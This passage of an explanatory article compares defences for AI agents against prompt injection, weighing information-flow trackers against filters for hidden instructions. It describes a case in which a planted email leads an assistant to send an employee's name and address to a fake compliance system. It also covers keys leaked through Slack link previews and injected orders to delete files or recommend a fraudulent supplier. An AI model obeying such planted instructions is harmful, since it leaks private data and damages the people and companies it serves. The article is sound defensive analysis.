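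Cai and Wen's tracker, NeuroTaint, detected such flows substantially better than Fides on 400 test scenarios drawn from 20 agent frameworks. The comparison measured detection, not how many attacks NeuroTaint would block or how many tasks an agent could still complete. Broader tracking may well reduce the number of tasks completed, because a private record influences almost everything an agent writes after reading it, and a system that blocked all of that would be useless. Someone or something has to decide what the agent may release. FlowSeal leaves part of that decision to a model, which can make mistakes, but it gives the model a much narrower question than the agent faces.

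### Filters that look for injected instructions

A filter is meant to stop the attack earlier, by detecting hidden instructions before the agent reads them. It is easy to add to an existing product and removes no features, so it appeals to companies that can't redesign their agents.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks. Its example is a 2025 email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company's restructuring. The email asks the recipient's assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", which was really a way to leak them. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. Recognising it would require knowing whether the sender was a colleague and whether the company had such a system. OpenAI compares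 the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it favours the company's own design. But Microsoft's experience supports it, since Microsoft's filter missed the emails in both EchoLeak and ReLeak.

Filters and information-flow designs can't be compared directly using the published numbers. FlowSeal's 3.3% is the share of secrets leaked in tests without prompt injection. The 95% that some filter vendors advertise is the share of attacks caught, which depends on which attacks the vendor tried. Improvements in the models are also hard to interpret. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model from four months earlier. That could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and only the second would reassure a company whose agent reads thousands of emails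 a day.

A developer with limited time should turn off link previews and close the agent's other outgoing routes before buying a filter. If a filter is the only defence and it misses a malicious email, the model may write a link containing the key, and Slack will fetch it. If previews are off and the agent has no other way to send data, the same email may still produce a strange answer, but the key stays inside the company unless someone clicks the link.

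A filter for hidden instructions can still prevent harm that blocking links can't, because some of these instructions don't involve sending data out. They might tell an agent to delete files or to recommend a fraudulent supplier in a summary. The filter's alerts can also reveal that someone is targeting the company, even if the attacker's next message gets through.
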